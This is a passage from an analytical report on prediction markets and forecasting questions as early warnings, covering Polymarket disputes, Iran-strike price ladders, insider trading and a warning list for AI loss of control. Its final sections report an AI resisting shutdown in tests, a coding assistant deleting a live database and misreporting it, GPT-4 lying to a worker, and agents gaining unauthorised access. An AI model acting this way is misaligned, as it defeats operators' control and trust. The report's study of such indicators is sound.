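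For the same reason, the overall rate is a poor guide for someone writing questions about AI governance. Politics accounts for 20.4% of the disputed markets in Wen and colleagues' data and sport for 31.5%, but Jia and colleagues count more than seven times as many sports markets as political ones. A political market is therefore probably about five times as likely to be disputed as a sports market. This estimate is rough because the two teams sorted markets by topic differently and at different times.

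Disputes also matter more than you would think from their number. Wen and colleagues counted $972 million in total trading volume across disputed markets, and the suit market's volume equals a quarter of that. People are more likely to put up a bond and challenge an answer when they have money at stake. An equally vague question with ten forecasters and no money might never be challenged, and its author could wrongly conclude that it was well worded.

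### Predicting disputes from the rules

In one of two tasks, Wen and colleagues asked five language models with web access to settle 259 disputed markets. They told the models to search only for information from before the final decision and ran each model three times per market. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, matching UMA's final result in 89.6% of cases, while the weakest model matched it in 71.4%.

This measures agreement with the token holders, not accuracy. A model that answered No to the suit question would have scored a point whether or not No was right. The researchers also relied on telling the models not to read later news, so some models may have found articles that reported the result. If most disputed markets end in No, a program that always answered No would also have scored well, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

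The other task was to predict disputes. Four models read only the rules and timestamps of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets and had to classify each one. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues infer that disputes come mainly from real-world developments, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation, and that clear wording does not play a decisive role.

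Their data support this conclusion less strongly than the 57% suggests. Claude flagged 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the undisputed ones, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.7. If 0.4% of all markets end in a dispute, a flag raises the chance to 0.7% and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.3%. Even though Claude had read only the rule and some dates, a market it flagged was about twice as likely to end in a dispute as one it didn't.

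GPT-4o, the worst model, was right only 40% of the time, which is much too far below half to be bad luck across 1,098 markets. Reversing all its answers would have given 60% accuracy, better than Claude's. The text evidently contained some information about disputes, but GPT-4o used it the wrong way round.

A model's failure to detect bad wording also doesn't show that wording is harmless. An unclear word causes a dispute only if events fall in the unclear part of its meaning. If Zelensky had worn a field jacket all through June, nobody would have disputed the suit market, and the researchers would have counted the same rule as undisputed. Polymarket also clarifies some rules after publishing them, which may have prevented disputes over some badly worded markets. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications up to November 2025, most of them issued before anyone had proposed an answer.

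Wen and colleagues are right that events matter, and nobody in May could have known that Zelensky would choose a borderline outfit. But question writers control only the wording. Markets with different rules for the same event would be a better test, because only the wording would differ.

### Questions that machines write and resolve

Language models can write forecasting questions surprisingly well, even if they can't reliably see which ones will cause trouble. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that FutureSearch built to write them. AI agents with web access draft questions from news articles and company forecasts, then add exact criteria. Other agents rate each draft on quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it, and the system keeps only drafts with the top rating on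 all three. In autumn 2025 it kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts, or about 11%.

An expert then checked 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand and found that three should be annulled. From this, the team estimates that about 4% of the questions need annulment, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The interval around the estimate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate could be no better than that of Metaculus. The comparison also favours the machine-generated questions because they ran for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which gives their assumptions more time to fail.

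All three annulments came from missing data rather than ambiguous wording. A US government shutdown had stopped the publication of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the sources the question allowed did not publish the data needed to resolve it. A question needs a fallback source in case publication stops, and its author can prevent the other problem by checking what the source published last time.

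Avoiding annulment is also a weak test of a question's quality. Outside forecasters who rated a sample of the questions accepted 75% of them, dismissed 17% as trivial or uninteresting, and judged 8% so flawed that they were unlikely to resolve successfully.

FutureSearch's system also resolves its own questions. Three agents investigate each one, and a different model breaks the tie if they disagree. Bosse and colleagues put its error rate at about 5%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Its worst flaw is that it annuls too few questions. It annulled 5 of the 1,499, although the expert's sample implies that dozens should have been annulled.

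The agents also struggled to confirm that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The agents searched the news instead of the list and got the answer wrong. Many governance indicators depend on obscure registers like this one, so a person should check every No that is based only on a search that found nothing.

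Bosse and colleagues also noticed that when a large institution has announced a plan, a question on whether it will carry out the plan within the next three months almost always resolves No. Their examples include EU policy deadlines. Companies may act faster, since OpenAI kept each of its three advertising promises within about three months.

Kota tested three language models on 1,189 Kalshi questions and got 83.4% right by combining their separate answers. When the models debated each other first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models with the right answer switched to the wrong answers of confident models. When all three agreed with high confidence, the combined answer was right 97.9% of the time, but this happened on only 47% of the questions, which implies about 71% accuracy on the rest. The combined answers were right on fewer than 67% of the questions about companies, though there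 were only 50 of those.

Newer models would probably do better, but people can also use this method. Two colleagues could each resolve an indicator alone and write down their confidence before they talk. If they agree and are both confident, their answer stands. Otherwise, they take the question to a third person.

### The letter of a question or its intent

Whoever settles a borderline question can follow its wording or its purpose. Tradesports followed the wording in 2006, when it settled its North Korean missile market as No because there was no confirmation from the Pentagon. *Augur* (2015), the design paper for an early blockchain-based prediction market, describes the launch as clearly satisfying the spirit of the market but not its letter.

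The case for ruling by a question's exact wording is that everyone can read it in advance. Forecasters can't know what the author meant, and if a judge may overrule the text, they have to predict the judge's decision. People with money at stake will then put their effort into persuading the judge. Strict rulings also make authors more careful, because their mistakes have visible consequences.

Supporters of settling by intent can reply that most people who use a forecast never read the rule and see only a headline and a percentage. A price that drops to zero after a successful missile launch misleads them, even if it follows the contract. Settling by the exact wording also rewards people for finding gaps in the drafting, which takes a different skill from understanding North Korea. The more money people make from that skill, the less readers can learn about the world from the price.

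The suit market shows the limits of both principles. Each side could claim that the letter of the rules supported it, one by citing the clause about credible reporting and the other by citing the everyday meaning of "suit". Intent favoured No, since traders had treated the original market as a bet on peace and the war was still going on. But Polymarket Guide also mentions people with an equally real intent, who bought Yes hoping that some outfit would qualify on a technicality.

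Sometimes a rule's wording doesn't settle the question. In April 2026, Kalshi ran a market on which AI model would be the best that month. It paid out if a certain version of Claude was "top-ranked" at 10 a.m. on April 30, but the rule didn't name a leaderboard. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of betting by language models, excluded the market for that reason.

A platform can also decline to pick an outcome, as Augur's design does by letting people report an ambiguous market as invalid, which pays every outcome equally. Under that rule, someone in the suit market who had bought Yes for 10 cents would have received 50, and someone who had paid 90 cents for No would have lost 40. Holders of the cheaper side would therefore have an incentive to make a clear question look ambiguous. Kalshi's method of paying the last price avoids this windfall, but the payout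 then depends on when Kalshi stops trading.

For an early-warning indicator, the letter should decide wherever it is clear, and a written statement of purpose should fill the gaps. The author could add a clause like this:

> This question is meant to show whether the government is stopping its purchases from Company X. If the criteria clearly cover what happened, the resolver applies them. If they do not, the resolver chooses the answer that better fits this purpose and publishes the reason. If neither fits better, the resolver voids the question.

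If the suit market had stated a purpose, such as "to show whether Zelensky considers the war over", it would have settled as No without much argument. The missile market would still have settled as No, because its wording was clear.

The person who acts on an indicator can use evidence that the person scoring it must ignore. Suppose the defence ministry tells its offices by telephone to stop buying from Company X. The question about a written order would correctly resolve No, and anyone who forecast No deserves credit, but the contractor's managers should still start moving their software.

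## The strike on Iran: what market prices warned of, and how early

An indicator gives no warning until it occurs. But if traders are betting on it, the price of the bet changes every day, and a rising price might give warning sooner. Some readers already use prices this way. In January 2026 the publisher Dow Jones announced that it would show Polymarket's odds in *The Wall Street Journal* and other titles, and an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using such odds as leading indicators of security threats. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) cites both examples and tests the idea on Polymarket's trades from November 2022 to September 2026. Its main case is the US strike on Iran of February 28, 2026.

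### Twenty-five deadlines for one attack

Polymarket ran 63 markets on whether the United States would strike Iran, each with a different deadline between January 11 and December 31. One week before the strike, 25 of them were open. The seven with deadlines before February 28 later resolved No, and the other 18 resolved Yes. A week before the strike, a Yes share cost more than 50 cents in only eight of those 18, all with deadlines at the end of March or later.

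| Deadline | Price on February 21 | Chance of a strike by then, if one came at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 28 | 20 cents | 27% |
| March 31 | 63 cents | 84% |
| December 31 | 75 cents | 100% |

The December contract also covers strikes by February 28, so its price gives the chance of a strike at any time up to December 31, 75%. Dividing the February price by the December price (0.20 / 0.75) gives a 27% chance that a strike would come by the end of February if one came by December 31. Traders expected an attack, most likely in March. Someone who looked only at the February contract would have concluded that an attack was unlikely.

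Earlier in the year, traders had expected the strike too soon. On January 14 the contract for January 31 reached 78 cents, but no strike came. The February contract traded near 60 cents on January 30 but at only 7 cents the day before the attack.

The price fell to 7 cents at the end because little time was left, not because traders thought the danger had passed. On February 21 the February contract had about eight days left. If the 20% chance was spread evenly over those days, about 5% would remain for the last two.

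### Why 90% accuracy can hide missed events

Polymarket reported in March 2025 that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before resolution. It counted a market as correct if the price was above 50 cents and the market resolved Yes, or below 50 cents and it resolved No. Fan and colleagues prefer to judge warnings by recall, which here means the share of Yes-resolving markets that were priced at 50 cents or more at a given time before the event became public.

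Suppose traders bet on 100 questions about whether a government will suspend an AI model, and ten suspensions happen. Prices are above 50 cents for two of those ten and for one of the other 90. The market's accuracy is 91%, but its recall, the share of suspensions it predicted, is only 20%. A forecaster who put the chance at 5% every time would have 90% accuracy and zero recall.

Always answering No would have been right for 74% of the Yes/No markets that Polymarket had settled by September 2026. For Iran, one week before the strike, accuracy was 60% (15 of 25) and recall was 44% (8 of 18).

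Recall can mislead too, because a forecaster who always predicts the event has perfect recall. It needs to be reported alongside precision, the share of warnings that were followed by the event. In the example, precision is two out of three.

### Surprises compared with scheduled decisions

Fan and colleagues started from 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts and picked out 208 unscheduled events that happened, such as strikes, ceasefires and talks. They dated each event by the first web report that met the market's rule. An AI agent searched for that report twice, and a third search settled any disagreement. For comparison, the researchers used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, because traders know the dates of those decisions in advance.

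Each event was tracked through its most heavily traded contract that resolved Yes. One day before the first report, 109 of the 193 geopolitical contracts then trading cost at least 50 cents, a recall of 56%. All 51 central bank contracts did. Seven days before, recall was 43% for geopolitical contracts and 98% for central bank contracts.

Recall for the geopolitical events rose to 64% six hours before the report and to 78% one minute before it. Some of that late rise may not be foresight, because the dates are precise only to within hours and traders may have been reacting to earlier reports that the searches missed.

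Prices gave much stronger warning of some kinds of events than others. One day before the event, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for military strikes and for ceasefires. None of these events was scheduled in advance, so a fixed date can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that people who want a meeting have little reason to hide it, while a country planning an attack hides it if it can.

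Prices also depended on the contract's deadline. The median price one day before the event was 10 cents for contracts that expired within a day after it and 78 cents for those that expired at least 90 days after it. The researchers found no sign that heavier trading brought earlier warning. In the week ending March 1, bettors put a record $425.4 million on Polymarket's geopolitical questions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026), yet the February contract was at 7 cents on the eve of the strike.

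Even 56% makes market prices look more useful as warnings than they are, because it covers only events that someone had written a question about. A government action that no question writer imagined has no price. For 76 of the 208 events, the main contract opened less than a week before the event, so it could not have given an earlier warning.

### Splitting a forecast into whether and when

To measure how much prices revealed about dates, Fan and colleagues grouped 1,551 contracts into 338 deadline ladders and read each ladder, on each day, as a single forecast. They scored it by the logarithm of the probability that it had given to what happened. That probability is a product, the chance that the event happens at all times the chance that it falls in a certain period if it happens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score splits exactly into two parts. With only the three Iranian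 deadlines above, the forecast of February 21 scores:

log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27

−2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9

A perfect score is zero, so nearly all of the loss came from the date. Traders still knew something about the date, since they gave a strike by February 28 a 20% chance. If they had spread the 75% evenly over the rest of the year, they would have given that period less than 4%.

The researchers therefore compared each part of the forecast with a reference that lacked the information being tested. For whether the event would happen, the reference was how often events in similar ladders had happened. For when it would happen, the reference kept the market's overall probability and spread it evenly over the remaining days. They measured the gain over the reference in bits, where one bit means that prices gave the actual outcome twice as much probability as the reference did.

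Across 12,573 daily readings of ladders, market prices improved on the reference by an average of 0.25 bits on whether an event would happen and 0.04 bits on when. This means prices assigned about 19% more probability than the reference to the right answer on whether it would happen, and about 3% more to the right date. Only about one eighth of the information in prices was about timing.

That fraction is low partly because a ladder whose event never happened scores zero for timing. On days in ladders whose event happened, the timing gain was 0.11 bits, which is higher but still small. The uncertainty is also large because the ladders come from only 45 storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran, and the interval for the timing gain includes zero.

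Almost all the timing information came from days when traders already thought the event more likely than not. When they put its chance below 20%, their prices predicted the date less accurately than spreading the probability evenly over the possible dates. The researchers also took the market's predicted date to be the earliest deadline priced at 50 cents or more one day before the event. They could do this for 42 events. The predicted date fell a median of 18 days after the event, and was within three days of it in only 11 cases.

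### Reading a seven-day warning from a ladder

Many users want to know whether something will happen this week, and a market often has no contract with that deadline. Suppose the nearest one is 30 days away and costs 30 cents. If the event is equally likely on each day, the chance that it happens within seven days is:

1 − 0.70^(7/30) = 8%

Reading the 30 cents as a warning for this week would overstate the danger almost fourfold. When a ladder has several deadlines, the same formula interpolates between them. Fan and colleagues compared the result with the price of a single contract, the first to expire seven or more days ahead. The event followed within seven days on 494 of the 12,573 ladder-days, or 3.9%.

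| When the reader takes it as a warning | Recall | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The single contract costs at least 50 cents | 43.5% | 24.1% | 8 |
| The whole ladder gives at least a 50% chance | 18.8% | 44.5% | 20 |
| The single contract passes a level that catches half the cases | 50% | 21.1% | 7 |
| The whole ladder passes a level that catches half the cases | 50% | 26.5% | 9 |

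The likelihood ratios follow from the precision and the 3.9% base rate. A ratio of 20 is very good for an indicator, but a reader who waits for the ladder to pass 50% will miss four cases in five. Catching half the cases means accepting that about three warnings in four will be false alarms. That may be reliable enough to justify checking the backup system, but much too unreliable to justify switching suppliers.

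### Bets placed in the last hours

*From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that together made about $1.2 million on the contract for a strike by February 28. One of them, "Magamyman", placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance. The paper puts that account's profit at about $553,000. Rapaport's *Israeli police investigate Polymarket user who correctly predicted Iran strikes* puts it at about $430,000 and reports that Israeli police later opened an investigation into the bet.

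The trades are suspicious but don't prove that anyone traded on secret information. The evidence is stronger in an earlier case, in which the Justice Department charged an American soldier over bets on the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Mitts and Ofir also screened two years of Polymarket trading for a wider pattern. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in unusual profit. Profit was one of the five signals used to choose the pairs, so the high win rate is partly a result of the selection. They found that the win rate far exceeded what shuffled data would produce, but they accept that some of the patterns may be coincidence.

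In *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research group, reached a similar view with a different method. It examined "longshots", bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. Overall, 14% of them won, but in military markets 52% did. The 52% figure deserves some caution because many bets can concern one event. Before the American strike on Iran in June 2025, for instance, traders placed 19 longshots on three markets that the strike settled.

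The group also found that winning longshots in military markets clustered in the last twelve hours before a market closed. But a strike usually closes the market early, so any bet on a strike placed just before such a close wins. Someone watching the bets arrive doesn't know that the market is about to close.

Fan and colleagues ran a test closer to what someone watching the market would face. They used prices alone to predict whether an event would happen within three days, then added the recent net buying of new accounts, the largest accounts and accounts with a record of good timing. Accuracy on new data did not improve. It went from 0.935 to 0.923, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So copying suspicious accounts would not have given days of extra warning. The test provides little evidence about the last hour or two, when the bets on the Iran strike were placed, but few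 organisations could do much with 71 minutes of warning.

### Indicators whose outcome insiders control

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective sorts political questions by who decides the outcome. It rates the risk of insider trading as low when the public decides, as in an election, and medium when one person makes a personal choice, such as what to wear. The risk is highest when an institution decides, because advisers, lawyers and staff learn of the decision before it is public. Most indicators of AI governance track institutional decisions, as do indicators of product launches.

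Insiders have apparently already traded on AI launches. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* relays reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. It also describes 13 new accounts that bet $309,486 on the launch date of OpenAI's browser in the 40 hours before the company unveiled it.

Someone who only wants a warning benefits when honest trades by informed people reveal what they know through the price. *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by three professors of business law, makes a version of this argument. It proposes letting people trade on knowledge they acquired lawfully, but prohibiting them from trading on misused secrets or rigging the event itself. As an example of rigging, it cites a French investigation into whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature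 sensor to win a bet on the weather.

Many governance indicators have a sensor of this sort. Several drafts in earlier sections, for example, count an indicator as met if two news organisations quote an internal memo. This gives earlier warning, but an official with money on Yes could leak the memo, or write one to leak. If large sums are at stake, the author should either require the published order, which means losing the extra weeks of warning, or put the question to forecasters who have no money on it.

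Policing insiders makes the market price less informative for people who rely on it. *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that foreign intelligence services can track bets by US military personnel to anticipate targets and timing. If personnel obey, both foreign services and everyone else will learn less from the price.

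Deadline ladders create a similar conflict. In a sample of markets on Israeli attacks on Yemen, contracts on a single day averaged 10 cents, and those covering more than a week averaged 43 cents. A winning $1,000 bet made a profit of $9,000 at the first price and about $1,300 at the second, so exact dates reward an insider far more. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective would limit exact dates, but Fan and colleagues need several deadlines to read a near-term warning. Monthly deadlines are a reasonable compromise for most AI questions, since few users can respond within days.

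### Which AI changes resemble a strike

Fan and colleagues studied only geopolitical events, so applying their results to AI is an inference. The useful comparison between the two fields is probably how much decision-makers reveal beforehand.

| AI event | Closest geopolitical match | What outsiders knew beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Bundestag votes on the product liability law, October 8, 2026 | A central-bank decision | The date and the text of the bill |
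| OpenAI begins testing ads, February 9, 2026 | Talks that both sides want | The plan, but not the day |
| The D.C. Circuit rules on the Pentagon's ban, September 25, 2026 | Partly a central-bank decision | That a ruling would come, but not the day or the result |
| The Commerce Department's order leads to the suspension of Fable 5, June 12, 2026 | A military strike | Almost nothing |

Prices should work best for events like the first two. For a sudden government order, a price is more likely to show that the danger is real than to show when it will arrive. Traders likewise misjudged the date of Fable 5's return.

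A company that depends on one AI supplier should therefore base its tripwire on the price of a contract with a distant deadline. If it needs three months to switch models and waits for the one-month contract to rise, it will probably start too late. It could instead agree to start preparing to switch when the contract with the latest deadline passes 40%, even if the nearest one is still at a few percent.

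## Choosing which AI indicators to track: conditional trees and a loss-of-control warning list

Traders can price only the questions that someone has written, and a person who follows AI could write hundreds. Two organisations have published methods for choosing among them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked experts what would change their minds. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, listed worrying AI behaviours and ranked them by severity. Both focused on catastrophic risk rather than how AI is sold or regulated, but their methods could be used for any kind of change.

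### From an interview to a tree

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for early indicators of whether AI will reduce the human population to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Of these, 21 were experts on AI or existential risk and three were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records on many subjects.

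The interviewer first asked for the expert's probability of extinction, then for events that could happen by a nearer date, usually 2030, that the expert considered at least 10% likely and that would raise this probability a lot. The expert chose the best event and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming that event had happened. They then repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. Experts didn't have to write resolution criteria, because a separate team turned their ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

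A conditional tree arranges such events in branches, with a probability at each fork and a probability of the shift at the end of each path. Seven superforecasters later filled one in for four questions. A simplified version uses two of those questions. The first is whether a panel of experts will judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens are possible and could be made fairly cheaply. The second is whether AI will unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050, followed by an ineffective global response. The group initially put the chance of extinction at 0.94%. They gave a 2.8% chance that both events would happen, and in that case the risk would rise to 6.2%. If neither happened, the risk would fall by about half.

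Branches avoid the double counting that made "any three of eight" a poor rule for liability. The forecasters directly estimate the risk after both events, so they don't have to assume that the events are independent. But each extra question doubles the number of paths, so four questions give 16 paths and ten would give 1,024.

### Scoring an indicator before it occurs

Value of information measures how much a forecast should improve, on average, once forecasters know whether an indicator has occurred. Unlike a likelihood ratio, it accounts for how likely the indicator is to occur and what forecasters would learn if it did not occur.

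The simplest version uses squared error. The contractor who fears losing the government as a customer puts the chance at 10%. The squared error is 0.81 (0.9²) if that happens and 0.01 (0.1²) if it doesn't, so the expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090. For any probability p, it is p × (1 − p).

Now suppose the contractor will learn whether the defence ministry has issued its order. As before, the order has a 15% chance of appearing and would raise the forecast to 40%. If it doesn't appear, the forecast falls to 4.7%. The expected squared error becomes:

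0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.047 × 0.953 = 0.036 + 0.038 = 0.074

| What the contractor watches | Chance of seeing it | Forecast if seen | Forecast if not seen | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | – | 10% | 0.090 |
| The ministry's order (60% and 10%) | 15% | 40% | 4.7% | 0.074 |
| A minister's criticism (60% and 50%) | 51% | 11.8% | 8.2% | 0.0897 |

The order removes about 18% of the expected error, while the criticism removes less than half a percent.

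McCaslin and colleagues used logarithms instead of squares. With U for the shift and c for the indicator, their measure is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a forecast has moved from q to p. The formula averages the two possible movements, weighting each by its probability. Dividing the result by the value of learning the outcome of U itself gives a percentage of the maximum. On this scale, the ministry's order scores 19% and the minister's criticism 0.6%.

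### What the superforecasters found informative

Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The team used these quick scores, among other criteria, to draw up a shortlist, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. The final comparison was between 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

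| Question | Origin | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interview | 6.3% |
| AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | Interview | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interview | 1.7% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the alignment of superintelligence, by mid-2027 | Platform | 0.28% |
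| An AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test, before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions due by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

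The way the questions were chosen favoured those from the interviews. The team picked the platform questions for their popularity, and people often forecast a question because they care about the answer, not because it helps predict something else. Most of the interview questions had already passed a filter based partly on quick scores from the same superforecasters. So the result doesn't show that a typical question from an expert interview is nine times better.

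One forecaster's answer also produced most of the score for the question about shutting people out. That forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The formula gives this answer a score of 25%, while the other seven average about 0.5%. With squared error, it would have scored only about 5%, because logarithms give much more weight to changes in very small probabilities. Leaving this answer out reduces the average for the 2030 interview questions from 1.2% to about 0.8%, still more than six times the platform average.

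The scores were not very stable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute scores was 0.03. All of them gave the revenue question a zero in the one-minute round, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the 20-minute round. Scores for the later questions were more consistent.

McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts, who put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The most informative question for the experts was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both highly capable and demonstrably aligned with human intentions. It scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters. Chance could explain part of the gap because the groups were so small, but an indicator's score depends on whose forecast it is meant to change.

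### Which questions have resolved

None of the 13 interview questions had reached its deadline by early December 2026, although some could resolve Yes early. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four indicators to public forecasting, with deadlines in 2030 and 2050. The team considered these four the most informative.

One of the other questions has arguably been answered Yes already. The expert's idea was that a deployed AI system would do something deceptive and an investigation would find that it was no mistake. The question writers offered three ways to reach a Yes by 2030, and the third was that a leading AI company publicly reports "deceptive" behaviour by one of its own advanced systems. This condition did not require deployment, damage or an investigation. According to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 documentation,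 published in August 2025, that the new model deceived less than its predecessor o3. On a plain reading, that report meets the third condition.

The superforecasters had given this question a 32% chance of resolving Yes and said, on average, that a Yes would triple their estimate of the risk. A sentence in OpenAI's documentation is unlikely to have done that. The resolution was probably spurious, because the forecasters were imagining a costly incident and the criteria accepted a routine disclosure. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying participants again as the questions resolve, which would show whether they change their forecasts as they predicted.

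The question with the earliest deadline, 2026, was not among the 13. To resolve positively, it requires two of three things: three academic review articles generated solely by AI in reasonably prominent journals, three commercial apps written solely by AI, and a survey in which over 70% of leading mechanical engineering authors say they couldn't do their current research without AI. Whether the first two are met depends on what "solely" means, and the third requires someone to run the survey.

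Even the best-scoring 2030 question could resolve Yes without anything resembling a loss of human control. It resolves Yes if AI systems keep 1% of a country's population from a meaningful part of their money for a year. The question writers mention that British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019–20 over suspected financial crime, which would be more than 1% of the population if each account belonged to a different person. A bank that automated its fraud checks could therefore contribute to a Yes.

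### Seven behaviours and five levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, adapted the warning lists of Cold War intelligence to the loss of control over an AI system. They define this as a state in which the system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They based their list on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts in 2025, along with interviews and two crisis simulations.

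The seven indicators are:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- drift, a gradual loss of good behaviour after release

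Like Grabo, they distinguish indicators from indications, and the indications determine a severity level, from a baseline of 0 up to 5.

| Level | Main conditions |
| --- | --- |
| 0, Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, High | A consistent pattern of incidents in real use, two indicators in one system, or growing frequency |
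| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, Emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and the harm is large |

The levels matter more than the list, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, research or real use. An indicator that has already occurred can't give a new warning unless someone tracks how often it occurs or how serious it is.

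In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says the levels should help policymakers see when to pause, take stock and "stage a calibrated intervention". But the framework doesn't specify an intervention for any level, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies now. The levels are therefore not yet tripwires, and a minister told that the world had reached Level 3 would still have to work out what to do.

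### Three entries, tested and rewritten

**Level 4** is hard to apply, as the framework's main example shows. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that the data couldn't be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues identify three indicators in this case, as well as concealment and harm, all of which appear under Level 4. But they also call the case isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. The list of Level 4 conditions uses semicolons and "and/or", so readers can't tell whether meeting one is enough.

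Verma offers a better dividing line in the Q&A. At Level 3 people can still reverse the situation, and at Level 4 they may be losing that ability. A resolvable version could build on this:

> Level 4 begins when three organisations have published reports of separate incidents, all within 90 days, that each meet three conditions. First, an AI system in everyday use acted against a written instruction. Second, it caused a loss of at least $1 million or an injury that needed hospital treatment. Third, the operator could not stop the system, or restore what it had damaged, within 24 hours. A report by a court or regulator also counts. Level 4 ends after 180 days without another such incident.

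The numbers are arbitrary, but two people working separately could apply them consistently. The last sentence also adds a rule for moving back down, which the original table lacks.

**Self-preservation.** Outsiders could confirm this entry easily, but it would tell them little. In one set of published experiments, OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown procedure in 79 of 100 trials. A question that accepted laboratory results would have resolved Yes in 2025. The entry also includes "concealing errors", which requires a judgment about why a system gave a false answer. A more useful version would exclude staged tests and ignore motive:

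> **Will an AI system in everyday use obstruct an order to stop before July 1, 2027?** The question resolves Yes if Anthropic, Google or OpenAI states in writing that one of its systems, while doing real work, took a step that prevented or delayed a stop ordered by an authorised person. The incident must occur from January 1 through June 30, 2027 (UTC), and the statement must appear by July 31, 2027. A published finding by a court or regulator also counts. Orders staged for a test and faults in the stop control do not count. Otherwise, the question resolves No.

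**Unauthorised resource acquisition.** Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest detecting this through unusual network connections and permission requests. Those appear in company logs, which outsiders can't read. Sorting the cases is also difficult. The definition includes recruiting human help through manipulation, and one of their examples is a test in which GPT-4 lied to a freelance worker to get help with a task. They file it under deception, self-preservation and scheming instead. In fact, none of the cases they describe carries the resource label. The rewritten version relies on somebody outside the developer noticing:

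> **Will an AI agent keep unauthorised access to another organisation's systems for a day after its developer finds out, before July 1, 2027?** The question resolves Yes if an agent enters a computer or account without the owner's agreement or any person's instruction, and still has access 24 hours after the developer learns of the entry. All of this must happen from January 1 through June 30, 2027 (UTC). An entry that began during a test counts. The developer or the affected organisation must confirm the facts in writing by July 31, 2027. Otherwise, the question resolves No.

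The indicator includes the 24-hour condition because OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in summer 2026, so another break-in alone would be weaker evidence of a loss of control. A developer that can't end a break-in it knows about has lost at least some control.

All three versions depend on companies publishing what went wrong. If a company doesn't disclose a failure, the indicator could be marked No even though the failure happened. These versions will therefore miss more real cases than the original entries, which allow an analyst to use private evidence.

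### What each level should set off

A response makes sense only if someone has compared its cost with the chance and size of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm's AI agents save it $200,000 a month, and that an irreversible incident would cost it $5 million. Switching the agents off would remove the risk but lose the savings. Requiring a person to approve every deletion and payment would instead cost $20,000 a month and prevent 80% of the expected loss.

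If p is the chance of such an incident in a month, the expected monthly costs are:

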